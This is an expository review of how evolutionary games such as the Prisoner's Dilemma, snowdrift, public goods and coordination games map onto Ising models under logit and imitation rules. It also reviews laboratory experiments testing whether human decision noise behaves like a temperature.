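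These results do not carry over to lower noise. Roca and colleagues compared several levels of selection on lattices and scale-free networks and concluded that weak selection removes most of the influence of population structure. Wu and Holme note that the share of cooperators approaches one half as K grows without limit, but this is because their simulations began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

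### An abrupt transition on scale-free networks

In a scale-free network, most players have few links and a small number of hubs have many. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) reports simulations of 10,000 imitating players on such a network, with four links each on average, K = 0.01 and rare random changes of strategy. Each link also reduces a player's payoff by a set amount. With T = 1.1, cooperation is almost universal until this amount reaches about 0.58 and then drops abruptly. Near this critical value, the population jumps back and forth between the two levels of cooperation.

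The link cost lowers all four payoffs equally, so it does not change J or h and would not affect logit players' choices. On a lattice, it would not affect imitating players either, because everyone has the same total cost. It matters on a scale-free network because hubs have much higher total costs than other players, which reduces their payoff advantage and makes others less likely to copy them.

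The paper compares the jumps to those of a finite Ising magnet at low temperature. The time between jumps grows with system size in a square-lattice magnet, but it did not in the simulated populations, which rules out two lasting states in an infinite population. The paper attributes this lack of growth to the hubs, since one hub that changes strategy can set off a jump.

Comparisons of this kind describe a resemblance but do not provide a mapping. Wu and Holme make another such comparison when they write that K has the role of temperature in the kinetic Ising model. Both systems can change abruptly, but imitating players have no energy from which to calculate the threshold or the share of cooperators.

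### The two rules compared

The table compares long-run outcomes on large lattices with R = 1, T = 1.05 and S = P = 0. The logit figure for K = 0.3 is a mean-field estimate, which should be accurate because the coupling is weak compared with the noise.

| Noise | Logit rule, square lattice | Imitation rule, square lattice | Imitation rule, kagome lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| K close to 0 | 22.7% cooperate, or none if S is below 0 | cooperators die out | both strategies coexist |
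| K = 0.3 | about 43% cooperate | both strategies coexist, near the best noise level for cooperators | both strategies coexist |
| Very high K | almost 50% cooperate, nearly independently of one another | cooperators die out, though in a small population chance can let them take over | as on the square lattice |

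## Unequal players, larger groups and joint moves

Copying neighbours rules out an Ising energy whatever the payoffs. There can also be no such energy when players follow the logit rule, because the Boltzmann result assumes that the game has a potential and that players move one at a time, each considering only her own immediate payoff. These assumptions can fail when players have different interests, act in groups, switch together or plan ahead.

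### Players with different payoffs

Suppose that player i has her own payoffs Tᵢ, Rᵢ, Pᵢ and Sᵢ, and zᵢ neighbours. Comparing her two options gives her a personal coupling and a personal field:

Jᵢ = (Rᵢ + Pᵢ − Tᵢ − Sᵢ)/4

hᵢ = zᵢ(Rᵢ + Sᵢ − Tᵢ − Pᵢ)/4

Zimmaro and colleagues show that a game on a connected network has a potential exactly when Jᵢ is the same for everyone. The fields can differ freely, and the energy becomes

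H = −J Σ σσ′ − Σ hᵢσᵢ

Physicists call this a random-field Ising model when the fields vary irregularly from site to site.

The four-move loop shows why only the couplings have to match. Starting from mutual defection, player 1 switches to cooperation, then player 2 does, and then they return to defection in the same order. The movers' gains add up to 4(J₂ − J₁). The fields cancel because each player switches once in each direction. Each player's coupling terms add up because the other player changes her choice between those two switches, so the total is zero only if J₁ = J₂.

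Donation-game players with different costs pass this test, since J is zero for all of them. Each cooperates independently, with a probability set by her own cost and number of neighbours. Two neighbours with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and 10, 6, 2, 0 fail it, because their couplings are −1/4 and −1/2. But the logit rule uses only payoffs divided by noise, so if the second player is also twice as noisy, the two behave identically and the Boltzmann distribution holds again. Neighbours therefore need the same Jᵢ/Kᵢ, not the same Jᵢ.

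Universal defection remains the only Nash equilibrium, with or without a potential, as long as each player's own payoffs form a strict Prisoner's Dilemma.

Zimmaro and colleagues apply the mapping to the battle of the sexes, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different options. A player earns 1 for each neighbour who joins her in her favourite option, w (between 0 and 1) for each who joins her in the other, and nothing for a mismatch. If the options are +1 and −1, the coupling is J = (1 + w)/4 for both types of player. The field on a player with zᵢ neighbours is zᵢ(1 − w)/4 if she prefers +1 and −zᵢ(1 − w)/4 if she prefers −1.

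Suppose that everyone interacts with everyone, half the players prefer one option and half prefer the other, and w = 0.6. At high noise, both groups choose almost at random. As the noise falls, each group increasingly chooses the option it prefers. According to the mean-field equations, this divided state becomes unstable when K drops to about 0.37 times the number of neighbours, and one group then wins over most of the other. Below about 0.06 times the number of neighbours, the divided state becomes stable again, and the two near-consensus states are also stable.

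Sparse networks make consensus more likely than these equations suggest. If 40 per cent of players prefer one option and there is no noise, mean-field theory predicts that a divided population stays divided when w is below 2/3. In simulations of 1,000 players with w below 2/3, the division lasted when each player had 300 neighbours, but not when each had 30. With only 30, some players had unusually many neighbours from the other group, and when they switched, they set off a cascade.

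### A little matching pennies

When two players have different couplings, J₁ and J₂, we can write them as their average plus and minus ε, where ε = (J₁ − J₂)/2. For the players with couplings of −1/4 and −1/2, ε is 1/8. The ε terms form a game of matching pennies, in which one player gains by matching and the other by mismatching. Szabó and Borsos split every two-player game with two strategies into eight elementary games, and matching pennies is the only one without a potential.

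To see what a small component does, Szabó and Borsos add one to a snowdrift game between two logit players, with T = 1.4, R = 1, S = 0.3, P = 0 and K = 0.3. Solving for the long-run probabilities gives:

| Outcome | Snowdrift alone | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Only the column player cooperates | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Both cooperate | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Only the row player cooperates | 38.0% | 34.5% |

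With ε = 0.1, the players move down the rows of this table, and from the last row back to the first, more often than they move the other way. Szabó and Borsos compare the effect to congestion. The rarest outcome acts as a bottleneck, and probability builds up in the outcome just before it. (They name mutual defection as the rarest outcome, but with these payoffs it is mutual cooperation.)

On a square lattice, the two types of player can occupy opposite colours of a chessboard pattern. *Congestion phenomena caused by matching pennies in evolutionary games* (2015) reports that the population then favours one chequerboard of cooperators and defectors over its opposite, with the sign of ε determining which. A field pointing up on one colour and down on the other would have a similar effect, but here the players keep cycling and detailed balance fails.

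The size of ε matters most at low noise. If ε is less than both (T − 1)/2 and S/2 (below 0.15 in this example), it never changes which option is better for a player. The chequerboard then survives and the cycling dies out as K falls. With a larger ε, at least one player's best reply reverses, and the cycling can prevent any lasting order.

### Groups of three or more

Let Δ(n) be what a player gains by cooperating when n other members of her group cooperate. If all members face the same payoffs, the group has a potential, which is Δ(0) + Δ(1) + Δ(2) when three members cooperate, for example. This potential has the Ising form only if Δ(n) changes in equal steps, because each neighbour in an Ising model adds the same amount to a player's incentive.

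The linear public goods game meets this condition in the simplest way. With groups of g players and a multiplier of r, Δ is always r/g − 1 for a player who can contribute 1. The coupling is zero, and a player who belongs to G groups has the field

h = G(r/g − 1)/2

On a square lattice where each player forms a group with her four neighbours and also joins theirs, g and G are both 5, and the field is h = (r − 5)/2. With r = 3.5 and K = 1, 18.2 per cent of players contribute, independently of one another. On a ring with groups of three, the field changes sign at r = 3. Adami and Hintze's calculation from summed payoffs did not give this threshold.

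Other group games need products of more than two spins. For three players, the potential is

a₁(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃) + a₂(σ₁σ₂ + σ₂σ₃ + σ₁σ₃) + a₃σ₁σ₂σ₃

and matching it to the players' gains gives

a₁ = [Δ(0) + 2Δ(1) + Δ(2)]/8

a₂ = [Δ(2) − Δ(0)]/8

a₃ = [Δ(0) − 2Δ(1) + Δ(2)]/8

The last coefficient is zero only when the two steps in Δ are equal. Suppose that a project gives each of three players 4 if at least two of them pay 1 towards it. By paying, a player loses 1 if neither of the others pays, gains 3 if one does, and loses 1 if both do. The coefficients are then a₁ = 1/2, a₂ = 0 and a₃ = −1. These incentives have a three-player term but no pair coupling, so no ordinary Ising energy can describe them.

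The logit rule still leads to a Boltzmann distribution, because the proof works for any form of potential. At K = 1, exactly two players pay 82 per cent of the time. Known results for pair couplings, such as Onsager's solution, no longer apply.

A three-player interaction does not always produce a three-spin term. Zimmaro and colleagues' general payoff formula includes a reward for three players who all make the same choice, although they later restrict themselves to pairs. If this reward is the same for both choices, a₃ is zero and pair couplings are enough. If the reward is larger for cooperation than for defection, a₃ is one eighth of the difference.

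The network also limits which terms can appear in the potential. *Graphical potential games* (2014) shows that if payoffs depend only on a player's own choice and those of her neighbours, any potential is a sum of local potentials, each involving players who are all neighbours of one another. *Separable games* (2020) studies finer decompositions, including potentials that are sums over pairs. No three players on a square lattice are all neighbours of one another, so a potential there can contain only fields and pair couplings. This limit does not apply to public goods games played in groups, because two neighbours of the same player affect each other's payoffs through her group.

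Some incentives on the square lattice therefore have no potential. One example is a benefit that goes only to the cooperating player, and only if at least three of her four neighbours also cooperate. This incentive fails the four-move loop test, as constant-probability errors do in the stag hunt.

### Revising at the same time

When two logit players both revise at every step, each responds to the other's previous choice, and in the long run their choices at any given step are independent. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and K = 1, each cooperates 23.4 per cent of the time, the same as when they revise one at a time, but the share of time both cooperate together rises from 2.8 to 5.5 per cent.

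Detailed balance can survive this change, with a different energy. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) proves that it holds for players who all revise at once exactly when the potential is a sum over pairs. For Ising payoffs, the long-run probability of a configuration is then proportional to

exp(h Σσ/K) × the product over all players of cosh[(h + J Σσ′)/K]

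where the sum inside the cosh runs over a player's neighbours. This is not the Boltzmann distribution of the original energy. The three-player project has no pairwise potential, so its players lose detailed balance altogether if they all revise together.

Simultaneous moves also change how long a population stays in a state that the field opposes. In *The k-flip Ising game*, Kovalenko and Leonidov (2025) let k randomly chosen players out of N revise their strategies at each step, with every player interacting with every other. The coupling is positive and the field is weak enough to leave two stable states, as in a stag hunt but not in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, where the field is too strong. They study how many steps the population takes to move from the less favoured state to the other.

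At low noise, the average number of steps to escape first falls as the size of the revising group, k, increases, then rises again. Kovalenko and Leonidov calculated this U-shaped curve exactly for populations of up to 300, and simulations with 250 and 300 players agreed closely.

They explain the shape as a competition between two effects. On average, a step pulls a displaced population back towards its starting state by an amount proportional to k. The random spread of a step, which makes escape possible, grows more slowly. Their formula for large N shows where the difference comes from. If a fraction φ of players currently choose +1 and each reviser chooses it with probability p, the variance of a step, divided by k, is

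[p(1 − p) + φ(1 − φ)(1 − k/N)]/N²

When everybody revises at once, chance determines only what they choose, not who revises, as it does when one player revises at a time, so the second term disappears. Close to a stable state, where p and φ are nearly equal, this halves the variance per reviser. The extra revisions in each step more than make up for the lost randomness when k is small, but not when it is large. Large groups are even slower when time is counted in individual revisions instead of steps.

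When the less favoured state is barely stable, the escape time falls steadily with k, without the rise at large k. Kovalenko and Leonidov leave open whether detailed balance holds when the number of revisers is strictly between one and N.

### Neighbours who switch together

In *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*, Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty (2026) let neighbours agree on a joint move, rather than just revise separately at the same moment. Players on a ring play the donation game. At each step, a randomly chosen player teams up with a random neighbour with probability p and otherwise revises alone. The pair change their choices only if neither loses and at least one gains. A player revising alone picks her best response, which is always to defect.

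If two neighbouring defectors both switch to cooperation, each receives b from the other and pays c on both of her links, so each gains b − 2c whatever their other neighbours do. Pairs of defectors therefore become cooperators when b is above 2c, and pairs of cooperators become defectors when b is below 2c. A cooperator and a defector never agree on a change, because every alternative would lower the defector's payoff.

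For p between 0 and 1, everyone ends up defecting if b is at most 2c, while cooperation persists if b is higher. An approximation that tracks neighbouring pairs gives the long-run fraction of cooperators above the threshold:

x = [7p + 2 − √(4 + 12p − 15p²)]/[2(4p + 1)]

| Chance of collaboration p | Cooperators when b is above 2c |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.2% |
| 0.25 | 32.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.75 | 63.9% |
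| 0.9 | 72.5% |

The formula closely matches the paper's simulations of 100 players. It does not contain b, so cooperation jumps from zero to the level in the table as b passes 2c and does not rise further with b. At a fixed b above 2c, cooperation increases smoothly as p rises from zero. At p = 1 nobody revises alone, and the ring stops changing once no two defectors are neighbours if b is above 2c, or once no two cooperators are neighbours if b is below 2c.

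The Ising parameters of this game are J = 0 and h = −c for every b, so a threshold at b = 2c does not appear in them. They measure what a player gains by switching while everyone else keeps the same strategy. In a joint switch, she also gains from her partner's change, but the energy omits that part of her payoff. When two defectors start to cooperate, the potential falls by 4c although both players are better off.

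When b is above 2c, cooperators appear in pairs but disappear one at a time. Creating a pair therefore has no reverse move, so detailed balance fails however the energy is defined. The parameter p is also not a temperature, because these players never make mistakes.

The threshold depends on the network and the size of the coalition. Das Bairagya and colleagues show that two neighbouring defectors, each with l neighbours, gain from switching together if b is above lc, which is 4c on the square lattice. In a larger coalition, each member benefits from more partners. Four defectors in a 2 × 2 block each have two neighbours inside it, so they gain if b is above 2c. If the whole lattice switched together, b above c would be enough, which is true of every donation game.

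Das Bairagya and colleagues acknowledge that their players collaborate at no cost and always keep to the agreed move. Each partner would gain by immediately breaking the agreement, so the result depends on both keeping it until one of them next revises their move alone.

### Players who look ahead

Logit players respond to current payoffs. In *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game*, players instead minimise their costs over an infinite future, discounted at rate r. A player with choice σ incurs a cost of −Jmσ/2 per unit of time, which is lowest when she agrees with the majority. She switches between choices at random at rate 1 by default. She can change her switching rates, but this adds an entropy-based control cost with weight 2K.

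In a steady equilibrium of a very large population, detailed balance holds with the expected future cost v in place of the energy, so the fraction of players in each state is proportional to exp(−v/K). With only two choices, any steady state satisfies detailed balance, because the flows between them must be equal. The result is more informative for games with three or more states, where players could otherwise circulate.

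The phase transition depends on how far ahead the players look. When the population is almost evenly divided, the difference between the future costs of the two choices is the current difference, Jm, divided by r + 2. The advantage of being in the majority fades at rate r through discounting and at rate 2 through random switching. Putting this difference into the usual mean-field equation gives the critical noise

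K = J/[2(r + 2)]

Above the critical noise, the population divides evenly. Below it, the even split becomes unstable, and there are two stable equilibria with opposite majorities. With J = 1, the critical noise is 1/6 for r = 1 and approaches 1/4 as the players become very patient, so a majority can persist at higher noise when players are more patient.

Just below the transition, the magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance from the critical point, as in the mean-field Ising model. This exponent depends on the control cost. An earlier game by Höfer and Soner has the same critical point but a quadratic control cost, and its magnetisation grows linearly with the distance, so a game with two states and a pull towards the majority does not always behave like the Ising model.

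The model has no field, so it resembles a stag hunt in which neither choice has an advantage. If we apply the same equations to the donation game, the cost of cooperating still favours defection and the benefit b cancels again. Looking ahead does not help cooperators here, because in a very large population one player's choice has no effect on what the others do later.

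## Whether people's errors behave like temperature

If the noise in people's decisions works like a temperature, people should make fewer mistakes when a mistake loses them more payoff, and the log-odds of a mistake should fall in proportion to that loss. The K measured in one game should also predict behaviour in another. Experiments can test both predictions. They can also show whether people compare their own two options, as under the logit rule, or their own earnings with a neighbour's, as under the imitation rule.

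### Students on a small lattice

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 biology students play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money, in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges. The payoffs were T = 40 cents, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0. In each of 25 rounds, all players chose at once, then saw the choices and earnings of their four neighbours. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while the experimenters reshuffled the players within each of the other ten groups after every round.

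Greed and fear are both 10 cents here, so this is a donation game with 10 cents added to every payoff. J is zero, and cooperating always costs a player 40 cents per round. A logit player would therefore cooperate with the same probability regardless of what she and her neighbours did in the previous round.

The students behaved differently. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. Under the logit rule, that rate implies a K of 36 cents, at which cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated should have defected 75 per cent of the time. They did so in 28 per cent of cases, although there were only 45 such cases. Pure copying does not fit the results either, because under it players never switch when all their neighbours have made the same choice as them.

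Reluctance to change could explain these two figures. If players usually kept their last choice and only sometimes applied the logit rule, a K of about 3.50 euros would fit both, and the long-run distribution would still be Boltzmann's. But the number of cooperating neighbours would then have no effect. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found an effect. When more of their neighbours cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, while those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. The researchers call this "moody conditional cooperation".

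Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi formula to the gap in earnings between a player and her best-paid neighbour with the opposite strategy. The fit gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro, or a K of about 83 cents. Players switched more often when the neighbour was further ahead, as the imitation rule predicts, but cooperators and defectors did not follow the same curve. When the two groups were fitted separately, cooperators who earned the same as this neighbour switched 53 per cent of the time, and defectors 31 per cent. The imitation rule gives 50 per cent for both.

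This K is 4.2 in units of R − P. Simulated cooperators on the square lattice do best near K = 0.3, so the students were more than ten times as noisy. Their noise also declined with experience. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the level of cooperation by simulating players who chose at random 76 per cent of the time at first and about 30 per cent by the end, and otherwise copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. Clusters of cooperators cannot last with so much random choice. This may be why cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined in much the same way whether or not the neighbours changed.

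### Whether people copy better-paid neighbours

*The Future of Social Experimenting*, a commentary on these results, limits the conclusion to the time spans that experiments can cover. A larger and longer experiment gave a similar result. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. The volunteers played a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0 cents, in three parts of 47 to 60 rounds. In the first part, cooperation fell from above 50 per cent to about 20 per cent.

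More than 70 per cent of choices matched those of the best-paid neighbour, but with only two choices available, many matches occur by chance. The researchers found a similar number of matches when they shuffled the players' positions in the data a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of choices. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported copying the best-paid neighbour. The 2012 reanalysis of the students' data did find slightly more matches than chance would produce. According to the same reanalysis, defection was nearly always the best-paid choice in view, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying.

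Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested copying more directly by hiding the neighbours' earnings from some players. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices, with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 points. All of them saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw what the neighbours had earned. The fitted regression gives these probabilities of switching:

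| Neighbours' lead in earnings | Earnings hidden | Earnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points | 35% | 44% |
| 20 points | 41% | 60% |

So people do respond to their neighbours' success when they can see it. But about two fifths of the slope remains when they cannot see it, because a player who has a bad round tends to have earned less than her neighbours. A Fermi curve fitted to earnings gaps, like that of Traulsen and colleagues, can therefore overstate how much people copy their neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts add that the response to visible earnings might be emotional rather than deliberate imitation.

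With earnings shown, the slope corresponds to a K of 15.5 points, or 31 cents. This is well below the 83 cents in the earlier experiment, but the stakes were lower too. Divided by R − P, the two values are similar, at 3.9 and 4.2, as we would expect if noise grew in proportion to the stakes. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies fitted different curves to different groups of people.

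Copying models also predict that the network affects cooperation. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes an experiment in which 625 people played on a 25 × 25 lattice and another group played on a network where some players had many more links than others. Cooperation fell from about 60 to about 35 per cent on both networks. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) shows that a mixture of defectors, cooperators and moody conditional cooperators reaches the same level of cooperation on very different networks.

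A single noise level cannot describe such a mixture. In the last part of the 169-person experiment, 33 people defected in all 58 rounds. If everyone had cooperated independently 20 per cent of the time, each person would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of doing this. An Ising model can still represent people with different biases by giving each player a different field, but moody cooperation conflicts with the payoffs more directly. In this game, each additional cooperating neighbour raises the cost of cooperating by 3 cents, yet players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours did.

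They may have been trying to keep their neighbours cooperative in later rounds. If so, the payoff lost in the current round does not measure what they expected to lose. The pattern changed when the experimenters shuffled the neighbours every round, which supports this explanation. But the students in the earlier experiment responded the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, so it cannot be the full explanation.

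### Whether costly errors are rarer

The best evidence that people avoid costly errors comes from coordination games. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found that 96 per cent of choices on their networks were best responses to the current situation. People deviated from the best response less often when doing so lowered their payoff more, and some people deviated more often than others.

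Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reached a different conclusion. They ran 12 sessions of 200 rounds, each with 20 people split into two groups. Everyone earned more by matching the others, but group A preferred to match on action a and group B on action b. Over 92 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round.

Under the logit rule, deviations should become rarer as the best response pays more, and more common as the deviation itself pays more. No session showed both effects at a significant level. In the pooled data, deviations became rarer as the best response paid more but hardly depended on what the deviation paid. Lim and Neary conclude that this conflicts with payoff-dependent errors.

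Their game makes this a weak test because whenever the better payoff rises, the worse one falls in a fixed proportion. In the first treatment, if k of the other 19 players choose a, a player in group A earns 57k/19 points from a and 43(19 − k)/19 from b. A regression can therefore barely separate the effects of the two payoffs. Errors that depend on the points lost would also become rarer as the best response earned more.

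Other results are harder to reconcile with a single temperature. When a was the best response in that treatment, group A deviated 2.25 per cent of the time and group B 20.85 per cent. Group B had less to lose by deviating (33 points compared with 57 when everyone chose a), but even allowing for that, these rates imply a K of about 25 points for group B and 15 for group A. People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for everyone else. A few habitual deviators could produce much of this difference. In exit surveys, some people said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome.

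None of this shows that people make an error less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself when it lowers their payoff more. In both 4 × 4 experiments, cooperating always lowered a player's payoff by the same amount, so neither experiment could test the claim. The loss did vary in the weak game, but people who had just cooperated responded to it in the opposite way to what the claim predicts. A better test would vary fear and greed separately, with new partners in every round.

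### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Players choose with noise but have correct beliefs about how often the others choose each option. In the logit form, each player applies the Fermi formula to the gain she expects given those beliefs. For identical players, these conditions give the mean-field equation of the Ising model, m = tanh[(h + zJm)/K]. Quantal response equilibrium lets the logit rule apply to a single round, without a long process of revision, but it leaves out the correlations that arise when players respond to one another's actual choices. For two players with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and K = 1, it predicts 22.7 per cent cooperation, compared with 23.4 per cent under the Boltzmann distribution.

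Researchers usually estimate K by finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If cooperating always earns L less than defecting and a fraction p of players cooperate, the estimate is L/ln[(1 − p)/p]. With L = 4 and p = 0.2, K is 2.9.

The formula also shows why a good fit to one game may mean little. For any cooperation rate between zero and one half, some positive K fits exactly. On the 13 × 13 lattice, for instance, cooperating costs 4.8 cents on average when a fifth of a player's neighbours cooperate, so a K of about 3.5 cents fits 20 per cent cooperation, even though the players did not respond to their neighbours as the logit rule requires. In 2008 Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved more generally that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of choices in a single game if the disturbances to payoffs may have any distribution.

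The logit form rules out a cooperating majority in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so no value of K can produce the students' initial cooperation rate of 70 per cent, at least if they cared only about their earnings in that round.

A stronger test is to estimate K in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another. *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* does this with games in which players choose how much effort to make and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. People made less effort when its cost rose, although the change does not affect the Nash equilibria or the predictions of theories based on imitation or best responses. A model with a single noise parameter accounted for average behaviour in the final rounds. The model maximises a "stochastic potential", which combines the potential with entropy, as the Boltzmann distribution does. The researchers then used the K from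 two-person games to predict behaviour in other games. This is good evidence for a temperature in coordination games, but the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments include no comparable test.

Even in coordination games, the theory's long-run prediction can fail. With little noise, the Boltzmann distribution favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, but in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced players settled on a different equilibrium that paid everyone more. Their reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that noise pushes groups towards the risk-dominant equilibrium.

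### Whether K is a fixed trait

A person's noise level may depend on the games she is used to. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2021) reports that how often people coordinate depends on the range of games they face. A fixed K would miss this effect. The paper tests the explanation that people have limited mental resources and use them where they matter most. Another version of the paper attributes about half of the observed noise to small errors in judging values.

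Evolution could also shape the noise level. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) models pairs of players who follow the logit rule, each with their own payoff sensitivity, β = 1/K. Each pair plays long enough to determine the players' average payoffs. Players with higher averages have more offspring, who inherit their β with occasional small changes.

In most Prisoner's Dilemmas, β rises without limit, so the noise disappears. The reason is simplest in a donation game, where the coupling is zero, so a player's mistakes never make her partner more likely to cooperate and only lower her own payoff. But as the whole population becomes more accurate, everyone defects more and average payoffs fall.

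Noise can survive if greed is much smaller than fear. The coupling J is then positive, and one player's cooperation makes her partner less reluctant to cooperate. With T = 1.01, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.3, two players with noise K = 0.2 each earn 0.223 on average. If one of them has K = 0.25 instead, she earns 0.228, because her partner cooperates 27.5 per cent of the time, up from 26.3 per cent.

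In many snowdrift games, β settles at a finite value. A noisy player sometimes abandons the equilibrium she likes less, and a more accurate partner then adjusts in her favour. In some stag hunts, the population splits into a noisy group and an accurate one. Couto and colleagues also found finite noise levels under four other learning rules, but not in the same games.

Their model suggests that noise need not result from limited mental ability, but it does not explain why people make so many errors in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It predicts that noise will disappear in the donation games used in the experiments. People might still carry over a noise level that evolved in other games, but these experiments did not test that.
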